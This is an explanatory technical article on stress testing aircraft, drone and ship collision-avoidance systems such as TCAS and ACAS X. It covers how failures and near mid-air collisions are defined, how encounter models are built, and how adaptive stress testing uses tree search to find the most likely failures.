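# Stress testing learned collision-avoidance systems and finding their failure regions

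## What learned collision-avoidance systems do and why they are stress tested

A collision-avoidance system detects another craft on a converging path and chooses a manoeuvre to keep the two apart. Aircraft, ships, drones and road vehicles carry such systems. In aviation, they are the last layer of protection, after route and altitude planning and air traffic control instructions, and they act mostly in the final minute before a possible collision (Katz, Moss and colleagues, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025). A system is learned if its choice of manoeuvre or its detection of other craft comes from optimisation or training rather than hand-written rules. Stress testing means searching for conditions under which such a system allows or causes a collision, and mapping where those conditions begin and end.

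Researchers developed most of the methods around two families of aircraft equipment. Airliners have carried the older one, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), since the 1990s. Engineers wrote its logic as a large collection of if-then rules. TCAS projects both aircraft forward in straight lines to check whether they will soon pass too close. If they will, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent and picks the direction that gives more separation. It then picks the gentlest instruction in that direction that still gives enough separation. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), replaces the rules with a computer-optimised table of numbers. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists six variants: Xa for large aircraft, Xo for special operations such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, Xu for large unmanned aircraft, sXu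 for small ones, Xr for helicopters, and Xp, a possible future version for light aircraft. TCAS and Xa advise only on climbing and descending, while Xu can also advise turns. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) lets large aeroplanes carry Xa in place of TCAS.

### One encounter, second by second

Suppose an airliner with ACAS Xa (the ownship) converges with another aircraft (the intruder). The ownship sends a radio query and the intruder's transponder replies. The delay of the reply gives the distance, and the reply contains the intruder's altitude, rounded to a fixed step. The direction is harder to get because the equipment has to infer it from small differences in the signal at the antenna. Many aircraft also broadcast their satellite position, which ACAS X can use once a transponder query has confirmed it. A glider may have no transponder,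 and then only radar or a camera can find it.

These measurements contain errors, so the system combines successive ones into a track, an estimate of where the intruder is and how it is moving. TCAS works from a single best estimate, while ACAS X keeps a set of possible states, each weighted by its probability. ACAS X looks up the score of every available advisory in each state, averages the scores by weight, and adjusts them for factors not covered by the table, such as a ban on descending near the ground. It then selects the advisory with the best result. The vertical logic has 16 advisories to choose from, plus "clear of conflict", according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021). If the intruder has a compatible system, one aircraft chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb", so that they don't both move the same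 way.

A pilot who hears "Climb, climb" may pull up after the five seconds that TCAS assumes, or later, or not at all because a controller has just said the opposite. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how new measurements arrive a second later and the whole chain runs again. By then the aircraft have moved, partly because of the previous advisory. A collision can therefore result from a series of decisions that each looked reasonable when the system made them, even if no component is broken.

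### Where learning enters

Learning can enter the chain at the choice of manoeuvre in two ways, and at detection in a third.

The ACAS X tables show the first. Their developers described an encounter as a Markov decision process: a list of states, a list of actions, the probability of moving from each state to each other state under each action, and a cost for what happens on the way. A near collision costs a great deal; an alert, or a reversal of an earlier alert, costs a little. In the vertical logic a state consists of the altitude difference, the two vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft are close horizontally. The computer then works out the expected cost $C$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$:

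$$C(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} C(s',a')$$

Here $c$ is the immediate cost, $P$ is the probability of arriving in state $s'$, and the last term is the cost of acting optimally from then on. The method, dynamic programming, starts at the moment of potential collision and works backwards.

A toy example with invented numbers shows one step of the computation. A collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert a penalty of 1, and the ownship is at the intruder's altitude one second before they meet. With no alert, the ownship stays at that altitude and collides with probability 0.8, so the expected penalty is 800. With a climb alert, it fails to clear the intruder with probability 0.1, so the expected penalty is 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 101. A descend alert has the same expected penalty. The table stores all three values, and the lowest, 101, becomes the penalty for being in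 that state when the computation moves back another second. The 2012 prototype had more possible trajectories than there are particles in the universe, but the computation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer because it doesn't have to list them.

No one writes rules in this process, and the result can surprise the people who set it up. Kochenderfer and colleagues plotted the best action against altitude difference and time to collision for a simplified model and found a notch in the alerting region that many engineers with years of TCAS experience had not expected. When the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and some time remains, the policy (the function from situation to advisory) delays an alert because a few more seconds may show which aircraft will end up higher.

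This is why the tables count as learned although they are not neural networks. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a Massachusetts computing centre, calls the method machine learning, but the label matters less to a tester than how hard the tables are to review. A reviewer can read a TCAS rule and judge whether it is sensible, but cannot do the same with millions of scores. The scores are also optimal only for the model used to compute them, and that model is incomplete. The 2012 version, for example, did not explicitly treat parallel runway approaches. The scores cover only a grid of states, so the system has to interpolate between grid points in flight. One advantage of a table over a neural network is that an engineer can trace any entry back through the recursion to the probabilities and costs that produced it.

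Neural networks are the second form. Engineers can train a network to imitate an existing table, which saves onboard memory. The networks made from the ACAS Xu tables became a standard test case for software that checks networks mathematically. Engineers can also train a network without a table by using reinforcement learning, in which the network tries manoeuvres in simulation and adjusts towards those that earn more reward. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022) concerns a system of this type. Reinforcement learning needs no grid, but Katz and colleagues warn that such techniques are often brittle and need careful tuning before the resulting logic is safe.

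The third form is learned perception, where a trained network finds the other craft in the first place. It matters most where craft do not reliably announce themselves. Ships broadcast their position through the automatic identification system, but a crew can switch it off. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, compare the alternatives. Cameras are cheap and show fine detail, but haze, rain, snow and darkness degrade the image; long-wavelength radar copes with bad weather but resolves small targets poorly. For haze the standard model of a degraded image is

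$$g(x) = f(x)\,t(x) + A\,(1 - t(x))$$

where $f$ is the clear image, $A$ the brightness of the air and $t$ the fraction of light that gets through at point $x$. A tester can lower $t$ step by step and watch for the moment when the detector loses the ship ahead. If it does, even a flawless policy downstream has nothing to avoid.

### What a good average hides

Engineers usually judge a collision-avoidance system by its average performance over many simulated encounters drawn from a statistical model of real traffic. They usually summarize that performance with the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The risk ratio is a sensible measure of overall benefit, but it does little to reveal specific weaknesses.

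Suppose a hypothetical system fails in one encounter in 1,000, and also fails every time in a particular geometry that arises once in 100,000 encounters. That geometry raises the overall failure rate only from 0.00100 to 0.00101, and a test of 10,000 random encounters has about a 90% chance of missing it. But an aircraft that meets it gets no protection, and a new approach procedure at one busy airport could make it occur daily. Every aircraft with the same logic has the same weakness. EUROCONTROL counts at least 25,000 aircraft with the current generation of TCAS. Four manufacturers build the equipment, but the avoidance logic is identical.

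More random runs would help, but the space of possible encounters is large. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) lists the seven inputs of the horizontal ACAS Xu logic: distance, the angle to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft are close vertically, and the previous advisory (one of five). Even ten values for each of the first six inputs, combined with the five advisories, give five million combinations for a single instant. An encounter lasts dozens of instants, and sensor errors and pilot delays vary throughout.

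TCAS, a rule-based system, has had a failure of this kind, so the problem is not limited to learned systems. Version 7.0 could reverse an advisory that was no longer working, for example from "descend" to "climb", but not if the two aircraft were converging in altitude and stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically. This mattered only when one crew was not following its advisory. Both conditions were met over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002. A controller told a Tupolev crew to descend while their TCAS advised a climb. They obeyed the controller, a Boeing crew followed their own TCAS and also descended, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people. EUROCONTROL reports eight more occurrences of the pattern in European airspace over the following five years. The designers had provided for reversals in general but missed this combination of ordinary conditions.

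Engineers made stress tests for TCAS by hand, altering recorded pairs of trajectories until they spanned and exceeded what radar had observed. The ACAS X developers reused those encounters. But these tests cover only the kinds of difficulty someone has thought of. The designers of an optimised or trained policy did not choose its behaviour case by case, so there is less reason to trust their intuition about where it will go wrong.

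### Failures, failure regions and thresholds

The usual proxy for a collision is the near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come closer than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Suppose two aircraft are flying head-on at the same altitude and the intruder holds its course. As soon as the ownship detects the intruder, the system advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The pilot reacts after 5 seconds, pulling up at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, and the ownship takes about 5.5 seconds more to gain 100 feet. The ownship therefore needs about 10.5 seconds between detection and the moment the horizontal gap shrinks to 500 feet. The encounter is safe only if the range at detection, in feet, exceeds 500 plus 10.5 times the closing speed in feet per second.

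| Range at detection | 300 ft/s | 500 ft/s | 700 ft/s | 900 ft/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 ft | safe | safe | safe | NMAC |
| 7,000 ft | safe | safe | NMAC | NMAC |
| 5,000 ft | safe | NMAC | NMAC | NMAC |
| 3,000 ft | NMAC | NMAC | NMAC | NMAC |

A cell marked NMAC, such as 5,000 feet at 700 feet per second, is a failure, meaning a single run that ended in a near mid-air collision. The failure region is the set of all conditions that produce failures, which here lie on one side of a sloping line. A failure threshold is the value of one condition at which the outcome changes from safe to unsafe while the other conditions stay fixed. At 700 feet per second, the range threshold is 7,850 feet.

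The table shows only two variables, but the edge of the failure region also depends on others, such as pilot delay. At 7,000 feet and 500 feet per second, the encounter is safe with a pilot delay of 5 seconds but no longer safe at 7.5. When sensor noise or pilot response varies at random, the same starting conditions can lead to either a safe outcome or a failure, so the tester has to choose a probability of failure at which to draw the edge.

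This region is also unusually simple, with one straight edge and a predictable location at short range and high speed. A learned policy might also have a separate failure region, perhaps around a range of 9,000 feet and a speed of 300 feet per second, where the network advises a climb and then changes its advice. A path across this second region would cross one threshold into failure and another out of it. A tester who stopped after tracing the first region's sloping edge would miss both.

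Some failure regions exist because no manoeuvre could work in the time left, as in the bottom row of the table. Others exist by design. When an airliner and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in January 2025, killing 67 people, the airliner's system was working properly and gave no manoeuvre instruction because of its built-in altitude limits, according to UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026). Stress testing mainly aims to find failure regions that nobody intended or knows about.

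### The order of a tester's work

Stress testing is a normal part of developing these systems. The ACAS Xu standard's scope text, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, lists it alongside hazard analysis and safety and operational validation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) used ACAS X prototypes while their design was still changing.

The tester first defines what counts as a failure and which conditions may vary, since a search can always produce a collision if the intruder may do anything. The tester then searches for failures and, around each one found, for the edge of the failure region. For a neural network, mathematical methods can sometimes check every input in a range instead of a sample. The tester then estimates how often the failures would occur in real traffic, and checks whether each one is real or a product of the simulator and whether any manoeuvre could have prevented it. If the engineers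 change the system, the tester has to repeat the tests, because a change that removes one failure region can open another. Any remaining failures go into the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

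## Defining failure and the conditions to test

The tester's decisions before the first run affect the results as much as the system under test does. For example, an encounter in which two airliners pass 450 feet apart at the same altitude counts as a near mid-air collision (NMAC), while one at 550 feet counts as safe, even though the aircraft do not touch in either case.

### How close is too close

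Testers count near mid-air collisions (NMACs) instead of collisions because collisions are rare even in large simulations, and because predicting contact requires the exact shape of both aircraft. Katz and colleagues explain that using NMACs lets a simulator treat each aircraft as a point. They put the probability that an NMAC is also a collision below one in ten.

*A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues, traces where the dimensions came from. In 1968 a study group of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counted any separation below 500 feet, in any direction, as a near collision. A 1983 safety study of TCAS introduced the present limits of 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, mainly because of the size of the aircraft that would carry it. Weinert and colleagues found no technical justification for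 the five-to-one ratio. The FAA's incident reporting still uses 500 feet in any direction, so its statistics would count a pass 300 feet directly above another aircraft as a near collision, while a simulation using the 1983 limits would count it as safe.

The same volume is far too large for two small drones. For drones with wingspans of up to 25 feet, Weinert and colleagues arrived at 50 feet by 15 feet. Two such wingspans add up to 50 feet, and the 15 feet allows for the drones' height and the extra height of a banked wing. The researchers also required that no more than about one in ten of these events would be a collision if neither drone manoeuvred. The volume meets that limit if most drones in the airspace are well below the maximum wingspan; a population of larger drones would need a larger volume. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *sNMAC-Initial*, the code behind the analysis, is labelled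 an initial assessment, with the final definition left to the FAA and standards bodies. Lipkis, Lee and colleagues nevertheless used this volume to test a prototype of ACAS sXu in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*. Like the other ACAS X systems, sXu takes its advisories from a table that a computer optimised for a specified model, not from a network trained on data.

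The smaller volume is about 1/670 the size of the NMAC volume, so a simulator that updates once a second can miss a failure unless it interpolates between updates. At a closing speed of 150 feet per second, two drones cross the volume's full width of 100 feet in two-thirds of a second.

Studies of drones among fixed obstacles use a clearance instead. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) tested PX4-Avoidance, which is not learned and plans its path with hand-written algorithms. They took a clearance of 1.5 metres from earlier work, which based it on the size of one particular drone. The margin leaves room for a sudden gust. They used it only as a guide and labelled flights as safe or unsafe by hand, because they considered a fixed threshold too imprecise. Hand labels can take the situation into account, but they are harder for another team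 to reproduce than a distance.

A ship can avoid a collision and still fail, because the international collision regulations also govern how ships keep apart. When two power-driven ships meet head-on, for example, both must turn to starboard, so a ship that turns to port breaks the rules even if it passes safely. Other rules are harder to test because they give no figures. They require ships to act in ample time and to change course enough for the other crew to notice. A tester might require a turn of at least 30 degrees, begun at least one nautical mile away. A system that habitually turns 25 degrees would then fail nearly every run, but it would pass them all if the minimum were 20. A ship can also obey every rule and be hit by one that does not. Testers should therefore count collisions and rule breaches separately.

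### Writing the definition as a formula

A search algorithm needs a definition that a computer can evaluate. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write the absence of an NMAC in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how quantities change over time:

$$\psi = \Box\,\neg(d_h < 500 \,\land\, d_v < 100)$$

Here $d_h$ and $d_v$ are the horizontal and vertical distances in feet, $\Box$ means "at every moment", $\neg$ means "not" and $\land$ means "and". A run fails if it violates $\psi$ at any moment.

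This gives only a yes or a no, which is little help to a search that has not yet found a failure. The same formula also yields a margin, called its robustness. For the NMAC it is

$$\rho = \min_t \max\big(d_h(t) - 500,\; d_v(t) - 100\big)$$

If the aircraft are 450 feet apart horizontally and 130 feet vertically at the worst moment of an encounter, the two terms are −50 and 30 feet, so the margin is 30 feet and the run is safe. If the vertical gap were 80 feet, the margin would be −20 feet and the run would be a failure.

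Corso and colleagues warn that the quantity with the larger values can dominate the margin. If two aircraft stay at least 1,500 feet apart horizontally, the margin is at least 1,000 feet, and it is the same whether they fly at the same altitude or 900 feet apart vertically. The margin then can't guide a search toward bringing their altitudes together.

### The risk ratio

The definition of failure also enters the risk ratio:

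$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{NMAC with the system})}{P(\text{NMAC without the system})}$$

Both probabilities refer to the same set of encounters. A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and a ratio above 1 means it makes matters worse.

The risk ratio depends heavily on whether the other aircraft also carries the equipment. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS, which is rule-based, cuts the risk by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of 12.5%) when one aircraft carries it, and by a factor of about 62 (1.6%) when both do and both crews respond.

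A low risk ratio can also hide a known defect. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) ran 500,000 simulated encounters with TCAS version 7.0, whose reversal logic contributed to the Überlingen collision, and with version 7.1, which corrected it. When both aircraft responded to their advisories, the risk ratio fell only from 1.61% to 1.59%. The defect appeared when one crew did not follow its advisory, and this average excludes those encounters. The improvement was substantial for some of the other combinations of equipment and pilot response.

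The ratio also combines collisions that the system fails to prevent with collisions that it causes. Suppose that 1,000 of a million encounters would end in an NMAC without any system. One system leaves 50 of those unresolved and causes no new ones. Another leaves only 10 unresolved but steers 40 otherwise safe encounters into an NMAC. Both have a risk ratio of 5%, but a pilot would have good reason to prefer the first because it causes no new NMACs. A tester can count the two kinds of collision separately by running each encounter with and without the system and comparing its two outcomes.

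The risk ratio doesn't count unnecessary alerts. A system can lower its ratio by alerting more readily, but only until crews stop trusting it. Developers therefore also measure how often it alerts in harmless encounters and how often it reverses an advisory.

### What stays fixed and what varies

A run has fixed conditions, which the tester sets at the start, and disturbances, which change during the run. In a simple road example from *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020), the fixed conditions are that a car starts 35 metres from a crosswalk at 11.2 metres per second and a pedestrian starts to cross at 1 metre per second. The disturbances are the pedestrian's movements and the car's sensor errors at every step. The car follows a hand-written driving model, not a learned one. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment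 of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, make the same distinction for ships, between parameters and time-varying inputs.

A test has far fewer fixed conditions than disturbances. Half a dozen values may describe the start of an aircraft encounter. If the intruder's vertical acceleration, its turn rate and one sensor error can change every second for 50 seconds, the disturbances add 150 more values. A tester can map a failure region across a few fixed conditions, but has to search the disturbances or sample them at random.

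Testers can treat some quantities as either fixed or random. TCAS assumes a pilot delay of five seconds, and a tester could fix the delay too. The model behind the ACAS X tables treats the delay as random, with a pilot who has not yet responded having the same chance of starting to respond in each second. If that chance is one in five, about 11% of pilots still have not responded after ten seconds, and a test with a fixed five-second delay would never include them.

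Corso and colleagues let the search choose any sequence of disturbances $\mathbf{x}$, however extreme, but attach a probability density $p(\mathbf{x})$ to each. The search can still include an intruder that dives at the ownship, and the low probability of that behavior is recorded with the failure. Some randomness may also be outside the tester's control. In the drone simulations of Khatiri and colleagues, the same test could pass in one run and fail in the next, so a single run shows little about conditions near the edge of the failure region.

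### Encounter models

For aircraft, the probabilities come from an encounter model. Katz and colleagues describe how researchers built the encounter models that preceded ACAS X. The researchers searched nine months of radar tracks over much of the continental United States for encounters, extracted quantities such as speed and altitude, and fitted a joint distribution to them.

Joint fitting matters because the quantities depend on each other. Suppose half of all aircraft fly low and half high, and that 20% of the low ones and 80% of the high ones are fast. Low, fast aircraft then make up 10% of traffic. A model that sampled altitude and speed independently would make them 25%, so they would appear in tests two and a half times as often as in real traffic.

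A Bayesian network handles such dependencies. It is a diagram in which arrows connect each variable to those that depend on it, and each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables that point to it. The probability of a complete situation is the product of the table entries:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

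An encounter model usually has two of these networks. The initial network generates the starting state, and the transition network takes the current values and gives the probabilities for the next time step. *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (Underhill and Weinert, 2021) examines models with seven variables: geographic area, airspace class, altitude, speed, acceleration, vertical rate and turn rate. The transition network updates acceleration, vertical rate and turn rate every second.

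The tables use ranges instead of exact values. Aircraft seen at 600 and 1,000 feet above the ground both go into a range from 500 to 1,200 feet, and the model generates every altitude in that range with equal probability. This loses information that a tester may need if the system changes its behaviour at a particular altitude.

When air traffic control is talking to both aircraft, their movements are related. For example, a controller may stop one aircraft's climb because the other is descending. A correlated model therefore generates both trajectories together. An uncorrelated model represents aircraft flying under visual flight rules without such coordination, so it can generate each trajectory separately and then pair them in an encounter. Using the wrong model would distort the test, because independent trajectories leave out both the conflicts that controllers resolve and those that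 their instructions create.

The data have gaps at low altitude and for aircraft without transponders. The older radar-based models stop at 500 feet above the ground because radar positions are too uncertain below that. Newer models use the positions that aircraft broadcast themselves, collected by volunteers' receivers, and reach down to 50 feet. Neither source records aircraft without transponders. Researchers represent those aircraft with the radar-based model of aircraft flying by visual rules, which an earlier study had compared with radar echoes from aircraft that sent no transponder reply. Underhill and Weinert could not repeat that comparison for the newer models, but they found that the broadcast-based model for single-engine aeroplanes closely matched the older radar-based model, and inferred that it could also represent aircraft without transponders. This evidence is indirect,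 because the data for both models came from aircraft with transponders.

They also generated a million three-minute trajectories from each model to see whether helicopters need their own model. Helicopter trajectories overlapped with those of the radar model by 88% in acceleration, 93% in vertical rate and 95% in turn rate, but by only 50% in the combination of altitude and airspace class. Helicopters manoeuvre much like light aeroplanes but fly in different places, mostly at lower altitudes. A tester who used the general model would therefore simulate the intruder's movements about right but generate too few encounters near the ground.

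Small drones have no comparable record. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) uses open-source data instead, and other researchers have used maps of infrastructure to estimate where drones are likely to fly. For aircraft that barely exist yet, such as air taxis, modellers have to rely on expert judgement. A collision found with such a model still shows what the system does in that situation, but any probability attached to it is partly a guess. Even a model based on good data gives only the mix of encounters, so the number per flight hour has to come from another source.

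### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues define three tasks that a tester can set with a failure definition $\psi$ and a disturbance model $p$. In the definitions that follow, $f(\mathbf{x})$ is the course of the run that results from the disturbances $\mathbf{x}$.

Falsification means finding any failure at all:

$$\text{find } \mathbf{x} \text{ such that } f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$$

Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability under the model:

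$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}}\; p(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{such that } f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$$

Failure probability estimation adds up the probability of all failures. It is the average of a function that equals 1 for a failing run and 0 for a safe one:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\big]$$

An invented example with six possible runs shows the difference. The pilot responds after 5, 8 or 11 seconds, and the intruder independently either stays level or climbs. The probability of each condition is in brackets.

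| Pilot delay | Intruder stays level (0.90) | Intruder climbs (0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s (0.70) | safe | safe |
| 8 s (0.25) | safe | NMAC, 0.025 |
| 11 s (0.05) | NMAC, 0.045 | NMAC, 0.005 |

Finding any one of the three NMAC cells completes the falsification task. The most likely failure, an 11-second delay with a level intruder, has a probability of 0.045, and the total failure probability is the sum over the three cells, 0.075. Koren and colleagues point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of every other failure. The total can still exceed that limit, and here it is two-thirds higher.

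If the modeller underestimated climbing intruders and their true share is 30%, the same three cells fail, but the most likely failure becomes the 8-second delay with a climbing intruder, with probability 0.075. The overall failure probability rises to 0.125. Falsification, whose result is unchanged, is therefore the task to rely on where the encounter model is weak, as it is for drones and air taxis.

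A good estimate of the failure probability can also help with the other two tasks, finding examples of failure and finding the most likely one. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) builds up the distribution of failures, which produces examples along the way, and the peak of that distribution is the most likely failure. Estimating the probability is difficult when failures are rare because it takes many runs. All three tasks require only the ability to run the system, not access to its inner workings, so they suit both optimised tables and neural networks.

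### Encounters that no policy can resolve

Some failures would occur whatever the policy did. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on with a closing speed of 200 metres per second. The ownship may only turn, and to avoid an NMAC it needs about 150 metres of sideways displacement, which is roughly 500 feet. It responds after 5 seconds and then accelerates sideways at 3 metres per second squared. Moving a distance $d$ from rest at acceleration $a$ takes

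$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{a}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 150}{3}} = 10 \text{ seconds}$$

Including the delay, the ownship needs 15 seconds to avoid the NMAC by turning, and the gap closes by 3,000 metres in that time. If it first detects the intruder at less than about 3,000 metres, no policy can turn it away in time.

The limit moves with each of the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Time to move aside | Minimum range |
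|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 s | 3,000 m |
| No response delay | 10.0 s | 2,000 m |
| Half the sideways acceleration | 14.1 s | 3,830 m |
| Both aircraft turn right | 7.1 s | 2,410 m |
| Small-drone volume (50 feet) | 3.2 s | 1,640 m |

The calculation also assumes immediate detection, perfect measurements, an intruder that holds its course and an ownship that reaches its full sideways acceleration at once. A real aircraft has to roll into the turn first, which raises the minimum range. Starting slightly to one side lowers the minimum range because the aircraft needs less displacement. The minimum range also depends on which manoeuvres the system can advise. The climb worked out earlier needs about 10.5 seconds to gain 100 feet, during which the gap closes by 2,100 metres. The ownship has to finish the climb while the aircraft are still 500 feet (about 150 metres) apart, so it could escape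 from about 2,100 + 150 = 2,250 metres. If an encounter begins at 2,600 metres, a system that can advise climbs can therefore avoid an NMAC that would be unavoidable with turns alone.

Such encounters can easily end up in a test. According to Weinert and colleagues, engineers have traditionally treated an encounter as close when a collision is likely within 15 to 60 seconds. At a closing speed of 200 metres per second, the aircraft would start between 3,000 and 12,000 metres apart, and at 15 seconds even a perfect policy has no spare time. Katz and colleagues show a simplified optimised policy that gives no advisory just before a collision, because neither a climb nor a descent would be enough to avoid it.

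Sitorus and colleagues use the terms of reliability engineering, which distinguish a failure, the event in which something stops performing its function, from a fault, the state responsible for it. In the turn-only example, an NMAC that follows detection at 2,000 metres is a failure, but it does not point to a fault in the policy. The sensor may have found the intruder too late, or the aircraft may be flying too fast for its sensor's range.

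Whether an encounter was avoidable must be judged from the moment the ownship first detects the intruder. If detection comes at 6,000 metres and the policy does not advise a turn until 2,500 metres, the encounter is unavoidable by then, but only because the policy used up the 15 seconds it had to spare.

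## Searching for the most likely failures

Random simulation finds rare failures slowly because nearly all of its runs are ordinary, safe encounters. Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses a search algorithm that chooses the disturbances and learns from each run which choices bring the aircraft closer to a collision. It searches for the most likely failure under the encounter model.

### An encounter as a decision process

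The designers of ACAS X modeled an encounter as a Markov decision process in which the ownship chooses the actions and the intruder's behavior is random. Adaptive stress testing (AST) also uses a Markov decision process, but its actions are the disturbances, and the system under test is part of the environment that responds to them.

In each simulated second, the search algorithm picks a disturbance, such as the turn and climb that each pilot intends to fly. The simulator moves the aircraft and passes the new sensor readings to the system under test, which may issue an advisory. The simulator then gives the search algorithm the probability of the disturbance, the distance between the aircraft, and whether an NMAC has occurred. The run ends at an NMAC or after a fixed number of steps.

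The search doesn't depend on how the system under test works internally, but it relies on the rest of the simulator, and Koren and colleagues warn that AST needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario.

### How the reward ranks runs

The search algorithm tries to maximise the sum of the rewards over a run. At each step the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without a failure} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

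Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus of zero or more, $d$ is the miss distance, and $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability (or, for continuous quantities, the probability density) of disturbance $x$ in state $s$. The reward uses the logarithm because reinforcement learning adds rewards, while the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The logarithms of those probabilities add up to the logarithm of the product, so the run with the largest sum is also the most probable.

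An invented encounter lasts 40 seconds. In each second, the intruder carries on as before with probability 0.9, makes one particular mild manoeuvre with probability 0.05, or makes one particular sharp manoeuvre with probability 0.001. Other manoeuvres account for the remaining probability. The scores below, for four possible runs, use natural logarithms, miss distances in feet and a bonus of zero.

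| Run | Intruder's manoeuvres | Sum of logarithms | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one sharp | −11.0 | NMAC | −11.0 |
| B | four mild | −15.8 | NMAC | −15.8 |
| C | one mild | −7.1 | miss by 600 ft | −607.1 |
| D | none | −4.2 | miss by 2,000 ft | −2,004.2 |

Run A ranks above run B because the encounter model makes it about 117 times as probable. The ranking depends entirely on that model, and a pilot might find run B's four mild manoeuvres easier to believe than run A's single violent one. If the true probability of the sharp manoeuvre were one in a million, run B would be about nine times as likely as run A. Modellers also have the least data on rare manoeuvres.

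Run C scores higher than run D, which steers the search towards encounters like C before it has found any failure. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015), initially gave a reward of minus infinity to every run without an NMAC. A miss of 600 feet then scored the same as a miss of several miles, so the search was little better than random sampling until it found a failure by chance. They replaced the infinite penalty with one based on miss distance.

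The scale of that penalty also matters. If the tester measured the distances in nautical miles, run C would score −7.2 and run D −4.5, both better than the two failures. The best strategy would then be to leave the aircraft undisturbed. The tester has to choose a bonus for failures, or an extra penalty for safe runs, large enough that every failure scores higher than every safe run. Koren and colleagues use a fixed penalty of 100,000 in their pedestrian example.

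Straight-line miss distance is also an imperfect measure of how close a run came to an NMAC, which has different horizontal and vertical limits. A pass 150 feet directly overhead scores −150, while a pass 510 feet to the side at the same altitude scores −510, although the second is only about ten feet from being an NMAC. Once a run fails, the reward does not depend on how close the aircraft came. Passes at 10 feet and at 90 feet get the same bonus, and from then on the search only looks for more probable failures. Many other falsification methods instead look for the run with the lowest safety margin.

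### Tree search over random seeds

The FAA supplied the ACAS X prototype as a compiled program with a hidden memory of the encounter. A search algorithm normally needs to return to a promising moment and try something else from there, but it could not do this with the prototype because it could not save and restore the hidden memory.

The researchers got around this with random seeds. A computer generates random numbers by applying a formula to a starting value, the seed, so the same seed always gives the same numbers. In this version of AST, the search algorithm chooses a seed for each simulated second instead of choosing the disturbance directly. The simulator uses the seed to draw a disturbance from the encounter model. To return to the twentieth second of an earlier run, the algorithm restarts the simulator and replays the first 20 seeds. The list of seeds therefore stands in for the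 hidden state and lets an engineer reproduce any failure exactly.

Monte Carlo tree search chooses which seeds to try. The root of the tree is the start of the encounter, and each branch is a seed for the next second, leading to a point where further seeds branch off. Each iteration simulates one complete encounter. It follows existing branches from the root until it reaches a point not yet in the tree, adds that point, and draws random seeds for the rest of the encounter. The algorithm then uses the total reward to update the average value of every branch the iteration followed.

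At each point the algorithm has to weigh branches that have scored well against branches that it has hardly tried. It picks the seed $x$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}}$$

where $Q$ is the average reward so far, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the point, $N(s,x)$ is the number of times the algorithm has tried that seed there, and $c$ sets the weight of exploration. The ACAS X study set $c$ to 100. Suppose that after 100 visits one seed has an average reward of −900 from 20 tries and another has −950 from 2 tries. The formula gives −852 for the first and −798 for the second, so the algorithm tries the second again despite its worse average.

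There are so many possible seeds that an algorithm that drew a new one every time would never learn which were good. A further rule, progressive widening, allows a new seed only while the number already tried is below $kN(s)^\alpha$. With the study's values of $k = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, the limit is about 25 seeds after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000, so a search of 2,000 runs tries roughly 320 different openings. The best run often occurs in the random part of an iteration, which the tree doesn't store, so the algorithm keeps a separate record of the best sequence found.

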